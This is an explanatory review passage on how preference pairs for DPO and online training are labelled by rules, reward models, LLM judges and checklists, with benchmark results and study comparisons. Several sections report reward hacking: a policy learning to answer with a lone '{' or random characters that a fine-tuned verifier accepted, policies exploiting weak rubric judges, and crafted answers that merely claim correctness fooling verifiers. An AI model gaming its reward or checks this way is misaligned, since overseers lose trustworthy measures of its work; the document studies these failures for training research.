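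Sampling more answers per prompt increases the damage from a blind spot in the reward model. Suppose 5% of the policy's answers have a flaw that the reward model misses, and it always ranks such an answer first. With four samples per prompt, a flawed answer would be chosen for 19% of prompts. The share would rise to 56% with 16 samples and 96% with 64, even with the same policy and reward model.

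### Accuracy by domain

RewardBench 2 gives an idea of how often reward models pick the right answer. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model scores one correct answer and three wrong ones, and passes if the correct answer gets the highest score. Random scoring would pass 25% of the time. The table gives the results for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, which was the best overall in Malik and colleagues' 2026 comparison, with an average of 84.1%.

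| Domain | What the reward model has to recognise | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | an answer that addresses the question | 98.4% |
| Safety | when to comply and when to refuse | 96.7% |
| Factuality | an answer without factual errors | 84.6% |
| Ties | any correct answer as better than any wrong one | 81.2% |
| Mathematics | the correct solution | 77.6% |
| Precise instruction following | an answer that meets an exact constraint | 66.3% |

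The last row covers instructions such as "answer without the letter u". The researchers checked by hand that meeting the constraint had not made the correct answer worse in other ways, so general quality gives little help in telling the answers apart. Programs had already sorted the answers by whether they met the constraint, so a simple rule handles the domain where this reward model is weakest.

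*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports that a language model grading answers against learned criteria scored 81.9% on precise instructions, compared with 64.1% for a Skywork reward model. On safety, the reward model scored higher, with 96.7% compared with the grader's 72.4%, so a single average would hide both differences.

The Ties domain covers questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model's result there depends partly on whether the gap in reward between correct and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones. A model that fails this test can give "red" a much higher reward than "green". When the policy has written only correct answers, pairing the highest-rewarded answer with the lowest turns that arbitrary preference into training data.

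Good results also require a well-trained reward model. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) includes a conventionally trained model with 0.6 billion parameters that scored 21.6% on safety and 16.4% on focus, both worse than random scoring. A developer who trained a small reward model in-house and never tested it could be labelling pairs almost at random.

Whether a reward model would rank F first depends on the model. RM-Bench, another benchmark, includes a hard setting in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. According to figures collected in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), an older 27-billion-parameter Skywork model got 88.9% of the easy pairs right but only 42.1% of the hard ones, where guessing would give 50%. A newer 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, trained on 40 million preference pairs, got 97.6% and 93.5%. The best current models are much less likely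 to be misled by length and formatting, at least on benchmark answers.

Those answers differ from the ones a filter scores in practice. RewardBench 2 takes its answers from 20 language models and some human writers, and some of the wrong answers were produced under instructions to make subtle errors or go off topic. Eight samples from one policy are usually more alike, so they may be harder for the reward model to rank.

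### Best-of-N selection

In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N answers to a prompt and a reward model picks the one to show the user. Highest-against-lowest pairing picks the chosen answer in the same way, but also takes the lowest-scoring answer as the rejected one. In both cases the reward model scores a fixed set of answers, so the language model cannot adapt to the reward model's weaknesses during scoring.

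Malik and colleagues tested how well RewardBench 2 scores predict a reward model's performance at this selection. They used an 8-billion-parameter model to generate 16 answers to each prompt in seven test sets covering mathematics, code, factual questions, instruction following and general reasoning. For each of 113 reward models, they then graded the answers it scored highest. Across the reward models, the correlation between average benchmark score and average test result was 0.87.

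The benchmark is therefore a reasonable first guide to choosing a filter for offline data. However, the 113 models varied widely in quality, and a high correlation across a wide range doesn't guarantee that the benchmark can separate the best few. The correlation also varied by test and was weaker for instruction following and questions about obscure facts. The experiment tested only the top answer, not whether the lowest-scoring one deserved rejection, and it didn't include training on the selected answers.

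Results differed in online reinforcement learning, where the researchers used 17 of the reward models to train the same starting model with proximal policy optimization (PPO). Suitable reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality, while some high-scoring ones helped little because they came from a different model lineage than the policy.

### Why accuracy is a poor guide to training results

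Two reward models can be equally accurate and still produce very different pairs. The scores in the pencil example rank the correct answer above the wrong one in 10 of the 15 pairs that contain one of each. A second reward model that orders the answers A, B, C, F, G, D, H, E also gets 10 of the 15 right. Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest gives F over H for the first model, but A over E for the second, which is probably harmless.

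Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, looked for this effect in a controlled setting. They trained ten reward models on the same kind of data but flipped a different share of the labels for each. They then used each model in turn as the gold standard and measured how much improvement a policy lost when it was optimised against one of the other nine instead. Accuracy against the gold standard had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N selection and 0.61 with those of PPO. Even so, reward models with similar accuracy led to quite different losses. Real reward models have systematic faults as well as random ones, so the correlation may be weaker outside this setting.

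Some errors can even help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed policy gradient methods, the family of online reinforcement learning methods that includes PPO. In the simplest version of their model, each answer y has a logit, a raw number that determines its probability, and training changes the logit at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big),$$

where π(y) is the current probability of the answer, r(y) is its reward and V is the policy's current average reward. An answer gains ground if its reward is above average, and common answers move faster than rare ones.

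Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and everything else has a reward of −1. The average reward is then −0.62. The best answer's logit grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62, or about 0.016, while the mediocre answer's logit grows at 0.20 × 1.42, or 0.284. The policy moves towards the mediocre answer first, and once it produces that answer almost every time, learning nearly stops. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay in reaching the best answer can be arbitrarily long if that answer starts out rare enough.

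This leads to three kinds of reward error:

| Kind | Error | Effect on online training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A bad answer gets a higher reward than the best one | The policy may learn the bad answer |
| Harmful | A common bad answer gets a middling reward | The policy may stall on it |
| Benign | The wrong reward is still below the policy's average | The answer usually gains no probability |
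| Benign | The answer is one that the policy almost never writes | Training hardly changes |
| Beneficial | A common, mediocre answer gets a low reward | The policy avoids stalling and finds the best answer sooner |

The stalling occurred in an experiment that used rule-based rewards to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model to meet two constraints at once. If one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, giving half the reward for each could lead it to learn only the easy one, while rewarding it only for meeting both constraints could teach it both. But in some cases, partial rewards worked where all-or-nothing rewards failed.

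Shang and colleagues also adjusted the usual accuracy measure so that it excludes misranked answers whose scores fall below the policy's average. They trained each of four small language models with 13 reward models. The adjusted measure usually predicted improvement better than plain accuracy did, but its correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

Only part of this applies to a fixed set of DPO pairs. Errors on answers the policy never writes are still harmless, because those answers are never sampled. If each pair consists of the highest- and lowest-scored answers, errors in the middle of the ranking are harmless too, because those answers appear in no pair. But scoring an answer too low can do more damage than it would online, because a correct answer ranked last becomes the rejected answer and DPO trains directly against it.

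### One threshold for many prompts

Bradley–Terry training doesn't guarantee that a reward model's scores are comparable across prompts, because adding five points to the score of every answer to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. Filtering answers to all prompts by the same minimum score may therefore not make sense.

Suppose the reward model scores the answers to a difficult tax question between −1.5 and 1, although several are excellent. A threshold of 2 would keep six answers to the pencil question, including F, and none to the tax question. Adding four points to every tax score would put all the tax answers above the threshold without changing their order.

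In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured how much the differences between prompts matter. They pooled 1,512 answers to 378 prompts, each with a human helpfulness rating from 0 to 4, and kept the 30% that each of six reward models scored highest. The average human rating of the kept answers ranged from 3.20 to 3.33 across the models. Random selection would have given an average of 2.83, and selection by human rating would have given 3.73.

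The researchers then subtracted from each score the average score of other, separately generated answers to the same prompt. This kept the rankings within each prompt the same but changed 23% to 50% of the selected answers. The average rating of the selected answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points across all six models. So the level of a reward model's scores contains useful information about which prompts have good answers, even though pairwise training doesn't require it to.

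A reward model's accuracy at ranking answers to the same prompt was a poor predictor of how well it selected across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on the same ratings in different ways. Models that learned only the differences between answers to a prompt ranked 76.1% of same-prompt pairs correctly, compared with 75.3% for models that also learned each prompt's average rating. But the sets that the difference-only models selected across prompts had ratings 0.12 points lower.

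Thresholds also transferred badly between datasets. A threshold that kept 30% of the answers to half of the prompts kept 26% to 35% of the answers to the other half, but on a related dataset it kept 46% to 60% for five of the six reward models. A developer who takes a threshold from someone else's work could end up with twice as much data as intended, or far less.

None of this affects which of two answers to a prompt is chosen, and shifts that affect all answers to a prompt equally don't affect a minimum margin either. The problem arises when the developer sets a minimum score for chosen answers. It is unclear how much this matters in practice, since a preliminary comparison by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found no difference between policies trained on data from the original and the adjusted scores.

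### Dialect bias from the training labels

Reward models can also learn social biases from the people and texts behind their labels. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They took 1,843 prompts with a chosen and a rejected answer from the original RewardBench and translated them into this variety, using rules that change grammar and spelling but aim to keep the meaning, so the correct label should stay the same.

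Accuracy fell for all 17 models, by four points on average and by up to seven, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. In one case, a reward model ranked a refusal first when the question was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" When the question became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", the same model gave the higher score to an answer that revealed a PIN.

The models also scored answers translated into African American Language lower than the originals, even when the prompt was in the same dialect. If a policy sometimes replied in the user's dialect, a filter using such a model would tend to label those replies as rejected. DPO would then train the policy to answer in mainstream English, even though no one had chosen that goal.

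The evidence from natural text is less clear. On 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, mostly from Twitter, six models gave significantly higher scores to the mainstream version and nine to the African American Language version. These texts had no prompts and looked unlike chatbot answers, so they are a poor test of a reward model. But speakers rated text from part of the translation method as only moderately natural, so some of the translations' low scores may reflect awkward text rather than dialect.

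Mire and colleagues suggest that the loss of accuracy comes partly from the scarcity of African American Language in preference datasets. If so, switching to another reward model may not help when both were trained on the same data. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) notes that a popular 8-billion-parameter reward model and a 70-billion-parameter one with a higher benchmark score were trained on some of the same data.

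### NVIDIA's switch from an LLM judge to a reward model

The preference data for Nemotron-4 340B, a model NVIDIA released in 2024, is an early large-scale example of these choices. More than 98% of the model's fine-tuning data was synthetic. Several intermediate versions of the model generated the answers to most prompts. For harder pairs, the developers sampled several answers from the best version alone.

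NVIDIA used a rule wherever it could. It labelled pairs for mathematics problems by comparing the answers with reference answers, and it used Python programs to check whether answers followed formatting instructions. Most prompts had no objective answer, so NVIDIA first used an LLM judge for these. The judge compared each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and NVIDIA kept the pair only if both verdicts agreed.

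In later versions of the dataset, NVIDIA replaced the judge with its own reward model, mainly because the reward model did better on Chat-Hard, a part of RewardBench where the two answers are difficult to tell apart. The reward model ranked 87% of these pairs correctly and the judge 54%, hardly better than guessing. Part of that gap came from the choice of judge, since GPT-4 models scored 70% to 75% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 81% in NVIDIA's comparison.

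NVIDIA used the scores to filter pairs as well as to rank answers. Its version of DPO included a term that trained the policy to imitate the chosen answer, so a poor chosen answer would do harm even if the rejected one was worse. When there was no reference answer, the developers therefore kept only pairs whose chosen answer had a high score. This left 160,000 pairs in the whole dataset.

The developers also worried that DPO would train the policy away from good answers that had scored only slightly below the preferred ones. In a further stage, they used a loss that aims for a larger gap between the two answers when their reward scores are further apart. After the first round of this stage, the share of prompts on which the model followed every checkable instruction rose from 61.7% to 78.2%. The developers had also enlarged the dataset to 300,000 pairs and relaxed the quality floor, so the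 new loss may not explain the whole gain.

The case for using a reward model instead of a judge is weaker today. In the *Poolwise* experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 as judges. The answers these judges selected had average ratings of 3.23 and 3.26, within the range for the six reward models. But even with ten ratings averaged per answer, one judge tied on 27% of same-prompt pairs and the other on 36%. A pairing step has to drop tied pairs or break the ties at random.

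## How rules and learned scorers compare on the same task

Rules reject correct answers written in unexpected ways, and reward models rank answers that they have no good basis for ranking. Only experiments can show which fault harms training more. A clean experiment would label the same answers with a rule and with a learned scorer, form the pairs in the same way, and train the same policy on each set. Most published comparisons also change something else, often how the pairs are formed.

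The studies also differ in whether they compare the rule with a reward model, an LLM judge, or a trained verifier, which is a language model fine-tuned to decide whether an answer matches a reference answer. Like an answer check, a trained verifier needs a reference answer, while a reward model needs only the prompt and the answer being scored. *Checking the Checkers* uses "model-based verifiers" for both trained verifiers and LLM judges that receive a reference answer.

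### Answer checks and reward models in DPO

In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared an answer check with reward models on self-generated solutions to mathematics problems. The policy generated eight solutions to each problem in the MATH training set. The researchers labelled the solutions with each method and trained a separate copy of the policy on each set of labels for one round of DPO.

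The researchers used two kinds of reward model. An outcome reward model gives one score to the whole solution, while a process reward model scores every step and uses the lowest step score as the solution's score. Both were trained on data that depended on checking solutions against reference answers, the same rule they were being compared with. The outcome model was trained on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. For the process model, DeepSeek-V3, a large general language model, marked each step as right or wrong, and the researchers kept a solution only if these marks agreed with the answer check.

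The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

| Labels from | Pairs | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | none | 56.7 | 49.0 | 25.4 |
| Answer check | random correct over random wrong | 63.0 | 53.7 | 25.7 |
| Outcome reward model | highest score over lowest | 62.2 | 54.1 | 25.4 |
| Process reward model | highest score over lowest | 62.8 | 53.9 | 26.4 |
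| Process reward model and answer check | also uses high-scoring wrong solutions as rejected | 64.0 | 53.9 | 26.5 |

For each policy, the answer check and the two reward models led to final scores within a point of each other. Each setting has only one score, so differences this small may be due to chance. The policy mattered far more than the filter, since Qwen2.5 7B gained at least 5.5 points with every method, while Llama gained almost nothing with any of them.

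The last row shows how an answer check can correct a reward model. If a problem has k correct solutions, the method uses any wrong solution among the k highest-scoring ones as a rejected answer. The pencil question has five correct answers, and the five highest scores in the earlier example belonged to F, A, B, C and D. F is wrong, so the method pairs it with A, the highest-scoring correct answer, and trains the policy to prefer A. The method raised the average by 1.2 points for the larger Qwen model but made almost no difference to the other two models.

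In a second experiment, Tu and colleagues ran three rounds of DPO on Qwen2.5 7B and retrained the process reward model in each round. Each round needed only 7,500 calls to DeepSeek-V3 to mark new solutions from the current policy. The policy's average score rose from 56.7 to 62.7 after the first round, 64.0 after the second and 65.8 after the third.

The evidence that retraining helped the reward model comes from a separate test, in which it picked one of 64 solutions to each problem. Each retrained version beat its predecessor by only 0.3 to 0.5 points, and beat a majority vote among the 64 final answers by 1.0 to 1.7 points. The gains from retraining were small, and extra rounds of DPO could have produced much of the policy's improvement without retraining, so it is hard to credit that improvement to the retrained reward model.

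The longest run used no reward model. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for six rounds on about 8,000 of the harder MATH problems and labelled its solutions by checking their answers. They raised the sampling temperature in the later rounds, which makes the solutions more varied. Average accuracy on five difficult tests rose from 32.0 to 48.2.

Two online reinforcement learning runs used the same starting model, the same amount of data and rule-based rewards, and averaged 48.8 and 47.7 across five tests. The DPO run took less than a day on four GPUs, while the higher-scoring online run took a day and a half on 32. The scores are too close to rank. One of the tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 0.7 points to the average.

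That result is better evidence about DPO than about filters, because all three runs relied on an answer check. It does show that an answer check is enough for self-generated pairs to improve a model substantially in mathematics. Tu and colleagues warn that DPO explores less than reinforcement learning and may stop improving sooner in long training.

### Rules and model-based verifiers in online reinforcement learning

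*Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested filters on a fixed set of answers and in online reinforcement learning.

The fixed set contains 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets, along with answers from several models. GPT-4o judged whether each answer matched the reference, and human annotators almost always agreed with it on a sample of 200. On the answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the filters performed as follows.

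| Filter | Correct answers it accepted | Accepted answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Checker from the Verl library (rule) | 78% to 92% | about 100% |
| Math-Verify (rule) | 88% to 95% | 99% to 100% |
| general-verifier (trained verifier) | 96% to 98% | 98% to 100% |

The ranges cover the four datasets. Math-Verify did much better on them than on Xin's artificial rewrites, so the rewrites overstate how often it fails on real answers. Math-Verify still rejected 45° when the reference answer was π/4, and it rejected more correct answers from strong reasoning models than from weaker ones. The trained verifier accepted most of the correct answers that Math-Verify had rejected, and it accepted few extra wrong ones.

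Huang and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter base model with GRPO, an online method that rewards each answer relative to other answers to the same question. One run used Math-Verify alone. In the others, a small language model rechecked every answer Math-Verify had rejected, a simple form of hybrid reward. The table shows each run's average accuracy on six tests at its best checkpoint.

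| Reward during training | Tests graded by a rule | Tests graded by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.8 | 42.6 |
| Math-Verify | 55.1 | 58.4 |
| Math-Verify, then a 1.5B LLM judge | 58.3 | 60.4 |
| Math-Verify, then the same 1.5B model fine-tuned as a verifier | 58.1 | 59.9 |
| Math-Verify, then general-verifier | 57.8 | 60.0 |

Adding a second check to Math-Verify raised scores by 2.7 to 3.2 points under rule-based grading, but by only 1.5 to 2.0 points when GPT-4o graded the same tests. On Minerva Math, the run with the LLM judge scored 3.7 points higher than Math-Verify alone under rule-based grading but 3.3 points lower under GPT-4o. The benefit is probably real, but its measured size depends on the grader, which is itself imperfect.

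The fine-tuned verifier's result does not reflect a failure later in the run. After about 450 training steps, the policy's reward surged while GPT-4o's assessment of its answers did not, and accuracy then collapsed. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol or a long string of random characters. In one case, the reference answer was 0.3 and the policy answered only "{", which the verifier accepted as a set containing 0.3.

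Fine-tuning had made this verifier better on ordinary answers. Among answers that Math-Verify rejected, its recall of correct answers rose from 49% to 62%, and its precision rose from 68% to 73%. Yet the policy did not learn to exploit the same model without fine-tuning, whose reward stayed close to GPT-4o's assessment during training. A verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of answers therefore did not predict how well it would resist exploitation by a policy trained on its reward.

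To look for weaknesses, the researchers wrote 13 kinds of deliberately bad answer. One kind merely asserts that the answer is correct and that someone has checked it step by step. General-verifier, the most accurate verifier in the earlier tests, wrongly accepted this kind 28.5% of the time. Two versions of another trained verifier, xVerify, which give a verdict without reasoning first, accepted it at most 1.1% of the time. A developer can run such a test in advance, but it covers only the tricks someone has thought of.

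For a first round of DPO on self-generated pairs, exploitation of the verifier matters less than the correct answers it misses, because a policy that has never trained against the verifier is unlikely to answer with a lone brace. Using a second verifier to check the answers that Math-Verify rejects would keep some correct ones out of the rejected pool.

### Checklists and reward models for open-ended instructions

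Most instructions have no reference answer, so *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) gives each instruction its own list of yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the text contain three commas?" This method is part rule and part LLM judge, because the criteria are fixed before scoring but a language model interprets most of them.

The method labels pairs in six steps.

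1. Four Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters respond to the instruction, which gives examples of varying quality.
2. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model studies these examples, lists the ways a response could fail, and turns them into questions with importance weights from 0 to 100.
3. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, writes two responses of its own.
4. The 72-billion-parameter model rates each response on each question from 0 to 100. It does this 25 times, and the method takes the average.
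5. If a program can check a question exactly, the large model writes one. The program gives 0 or 100, and the method averages this with the model's rating.
6. The response with the higher weighted average becomes the chosen one.

The researchers kept only the 40% of pairs with the largest difference on at least one question. They also added to every list one general question about whether the response addresses the request directly and suits its context. Without it, some policies had learned to write an overview of a response instead of the response itself.

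For comparison, two reward models labeled response pairs for the same kind of DPO training, and the 40% of pairs with the largest score difference were kept. The 72-billion-parameter model also rated whole responses 25 times without a checklist.

| Labels from | IFEval | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 72.5 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model, 27B | 68.0 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
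| ArmoRM reward model, 8B | 70.2 | 70.4 | 83.5 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| LLM judge without a checklist | 68.9 | 70.3 | 76.1 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Checklist | 72.6 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

The first three tests measure whether responses meet explicit constraints. The last two measure win rates on general requests, adjusted for style or length. The IFEval column counts prompts on which the response met every constraint under strict grading.

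The paper's title overstates these results. The checklist did best on all three constraint tests, but Skywork did best on both general ones, and ArmoRM also beat the checklist on AlpacaEval. The checklist's main advantage is that it never lowered the policy's scores, while both reward models lowered them on IFEval and FollowBench. But the checklist's gain on IFEval was only 0.1 points under strict grading, compared with 2.3 under more lenient grading.

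The most useful control is the same large teacher judging without a checklist. It left the policy worse than before on four of the five tests, so the teacher alone can't explain the checklist's results. Splitting the judgement into specific questions seems to explain them, although the checklist also used more ratings, with 25 for each question instead of 25 for the whole response.

One example, a request to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish, suggests why. Without a checklist, the judge gave 100 points to both a good translation and a garbled mixture of several languages. With one, it gave them 95.2 and 0. Skywork also preferred the good translation, but on another prompt it gave scores of 33.1 and 8.0 to two good sentences containing the word "dense". The checklist judge scored those two almost equally, at 97.3 and 96.6. The policy would learn little from a pair built from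 them, and the 40% cut removes many such pairs.

Programs played a limited part in the checklist method. On FollowBench, labels from programs alone led to a score of 73.6, labels from the judge alone to 73.8, and labels from both to 75.3. When training started from a base model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, adding programs lowered the score from 55.3 to 51.7. The way the questions were written also affected the results. Lists that the large model wrote without seeing the example responses led to a FollowBench score of 72.8.

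On the original RewardBench, the checklist was less accurate than Skywork in every category where both have scores. It got 80.7% of the difficult chat pairs right, compared with Skywork's 89.9%, and 71.4% of the safety pairs, compared with 93.0%. Here too, benchmark accuracy did not predict training results, but the low safety score is a good reason not to use these checklists for safety data.

Compute time is a practical limit, since scoring the responses to 130,000 instructions took about four days on eight high-end graphics processors. Using five ratings instead of 25 cut the time by more than half and gave similar results on IFEval and InFoBench, but gains on FollowBench were less consistent.

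All of this training used DPO, and the policy itself wrote both responses in each pair, so the results apply closely to offline filtering. A checklist might work less well in online training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies online against written criteria on medical and science questions, with either a weak or a strong LLM judge. The weak judge agreed with a panel of reference judges on 76% to 82% of verdicts, and the strong one on 92%. With the weak judge, the policy's reward rose sharply while the panel's assessment improved much less and then levelled off, so written criteria do not prevent exploitation if the model applying them is unreliable. With the strong judge, the reward and the panel's assessment rose together.

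### Symbolic rules and an LLM judge for refusals

A safety filter has to decide whether refusing a request was right, which depends on what the user is asking for. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) presents a method called Symbolic Preference Labeling, in which a language model describes the text and a set of rules determines the verdict.

The model, Llama 3.3 70B, fills in ten attributes. Six describe the prompt:

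- its topic
- educational framing
- historical framing
- fictional framing
- a request for a specific method
- a request for step-by-step instructions

The other four record whether the response mainly refuses, gives substantive information, adds caveats, or points to sources of help. The model reads each prompt once, without any response, and the result applies to every response to that prompt.

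Eight rules then turn the attributes into verdicts. A topic is sensitive if it falls into one of eight categories, such as violence, privacy or self-harm. A request is operational if it asks for a method or steps.

| Request | Response | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Benign topic | Refuses | Unjustified refusal |
| Benign topic | Informs | Helpful compliance |
| Sensitive and operational | Refuses | Justified refusal |
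| Sensitive and operational | Informs | Harmful compliance |
| Sensitive, with educational, historical or fictional framing, not operational | Refuses | Unjustified refusal |
| Sensitive, with educational, historical or fictional framing, not operational | Informs | Helpful compliance |
| Any | Neither refuses nor informs | Partial compliance |
| Self-harm, unless framed and not operational | Refuses and points to help | Justified refusal |

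A fixed ranking of verdicts puts helpful compliance first, followed by justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance. The response with the higher-ranked verdict becomes the chosen one.

Suppose a novelist asks which poisons appear in Victorian murder trials. The topic is sensitive, but the request has a framing and doesn't ask for a method, so the rules rank an informative answer above a refusal. If the novelist asks how to prepare one of the poisons, the rules rank the refusal higher. The rules produce no preference pair if two verdicts tie or if no rule covers one of the responses. This often happens with plain questions on sensitive topics that have no framing and don't ask for a method.

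For comparison, the same Llama model also served as an ordinary LLM judge. It read the prompt, one response and a plain-language description of each rule, and returned a verdict directly. Lyu and Rahmani found 443 pairs that both methods could rank. The two methods gave the same label to 350 and opposite labels to the other 93.

They then trained Gemma 4 12B with DPO on these 443 pairs, five times with each set of labels. They tested it on 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones and on 655 toxic prompts.

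| Labels | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.19% | 86.11% |
| LLM judge | 45.58% | 84.76% |
| Rules, with prompt attributes assigned anew for each response | 44.61% | 85.07% |
| Rules, with shared prompt attributes | 40.47% | 85.01% |

Models trained on the rule labels refused harmless prompts 5.11 points less often than models trained on the judge's labels, with a 95% interval of 4.69 to 5.53. On toxic prompts, the difference was 0.24 points and the interval included zero. The intervals reflect only variation between training runs, not uncertainty about the prompts or the labels.

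In the third row, the labels came from the same rules, but the model had read the prompt together with each response. The policy still refused 44.61% of harmless prompts, only 0.97 points less than with the judge. Most of the improvement therefore appeared when all responses to a prompt shared one reading of it, not simply when rules replaced the judge.

A plausible reason is that when the model read the prompt alongside each response, it assigned different prompt attributes to the two halves of a pair in 291 of the study's 481 initial pairs. A refusal may make a harmless question look dangerous. However, the instructions to the model also changed slightly between the two versions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of sharing. An LLM judge could also assess a prompt once before seeing any responses, but the experiment did not test this.

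The choice of pairs did not clearly favour either side. All 443 came from pairs that the rule-based method had selected, so no policy was trained on pairs selected by the judge. The same model supplied the attributes and the judge's verdicts, which probably raised the agreement between them. When Lyu and Rahmani recomputed the labels for a larger set of 465 pairs using prompt attributes from two other models, 409 labels stayed the same with one model and 396 with the other.

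The rules also depend on accurate attributes. Six people annotated 200 prompts, and the model's labels matched their most common answer 78% of the time for educational framing and 76% for requests for steps. In almost all the errors, the model labeled a prompt as having an educational purpose or requesting steps when most annotators did not. No one checked the response attributes against human labels.

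The refusal rates come from an automatic detector that searched the first 400 characters of each response for typical refusal phrases, so a response counted as compliant may still be unhelpful or harmful. The result shows that changing about a fifth of the labels on a few hundred pairs can measurably shift a policy's behaviour, but it does not establish which labels were right. Another model, Qwen3.5 9B, wrote the responses in the pairs, so they were not self-generated.

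### Labelling the larger model's answer as better

Some provenance rules work much better than the one that damaged safety in Wang and colleagues' experiments. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) used a rule that prefers the answer from the larger of two related models. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO, using answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as chosen and from a 1.5-billion-parameter one as rejected. The policy was about as capable as the larger Qwen model. They hypothesize that the policy can learn from the difference between the answers even if neither is better than what it could write itself.

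As a test of the labels, GPT-4o judged the same pairs and agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of them. This comparison is one of the cleanest available because only the labels changed, while the answers, policy and training method stayed the same.

| Test | Before DPO | Size rule | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 tests | 57.2 | 63.4 | 62.9 |
| MATH | 31.2 | 42.6 | 40.6 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 71.3 | 78.6 | 79.5 |
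| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 57.7 | 62.4 |

The two sets of labels worked about equally well overall, but GPT-4o's labels did clearly worse on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general responses. Geng and colleagues think GPT-4o's preference for longer answers was the cause. The policy trained on its labels wrote responses about 200 characters longer, and the test penalises length.

Disagreement with GPT-4o on one pair in five therefore did little harm to the average. The share of wrong labels may differ from one in five, because GPT-4o makes mistakes too. The size rule's errors may also have been scattered enough for the correct labels to outweigh them.

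The rule fails when the larger model's answers aren't better. Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, results improved as the gap in quality grew, up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale. Preferring the 72-billion-parameter model's answers over those of the 14- or 32-billion-parameter models made the policy worse. The 3-billion-parameter model was also easier to trick into unsafe answers than the 1.5-billion-parameter one, and the policy's average resistance to such tricks fell from 90.1 to 74.7 after training. Training on a more conventional dataset with GPT-4o labels also lowered it, to 79.1, so the prompts may account for much of the drop.

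One experiment comes closer to self-generated data. Llama 3.1 8B and a weaker 3-billion-parameter model from the same family answered the same 50,000 prompts. The researchers trained the 8B model to prefer its own answers over the smaller model's, then repeated the training with the labels reversed.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Average of 8 tests |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| Fine-tuning on its own answers | 62.7 |
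| DPO, own answers over the sibling's | 64.3 |
| DPO, the sibling's answers over its own | 63.2 |

The gain of 0.4 points is small, but reversing the labels lowered the average, so their direction mattered. The policy improved even though it had written every chosen answer itself.

Later work is less encouraging about the size rule as a general substitute for a judge. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) took a dataset of answers from many models, ranked by an LLM judge, and replaced them with answers from one larger and one smaller model, labelled by model size. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gained an average of 4.80 points from the original data, but lost an average of 0.14 points with size-labelled answers from five different pairs of models. Six other policies also improved with the original data, but three of them got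 worse with answers from one pair of Qwen models.

The researchers trace the problem to style. Suppose a feature such as bullet points appears with frequency p_c in the larger model's answers and p_r in the smaller model's. If someone guesses the label from this feature alone, the share of correct guesses is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert.$$

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, guessing which model wrote an answer from its use of bullet points is right 75% of the time. Adding more prompts doesn't help, because the difference in formatting remains. The policy can fit the labels by copying style, as Wang and colleagues suspected in their safety experiments. The effect can be stronger within a single subject, since models may format mathematics differently but letters the same way.

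The two studies are compatible. Geng and colleagues compared labels on the same answers, so the judge's labels mostly pointed towards the same model and its style. Curci and colleagues changed both the answers and the labels, and found that adding more pairs of models, still without a judge, recovered some of the lost improvement for most policies. The lack of variety among the models that wrote the answers therefore explains part of the difference, and the missing judge may explain some of the rest.

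If one policy writes both answers in a pair, bullet points are equally common in both before labelling, so by the formula, guessing the label from them is right only half the time. Style can then predict the label only if the filter favours it or something correlated with it. The problem returns when the policy's answers are paired with a sibling policy's.

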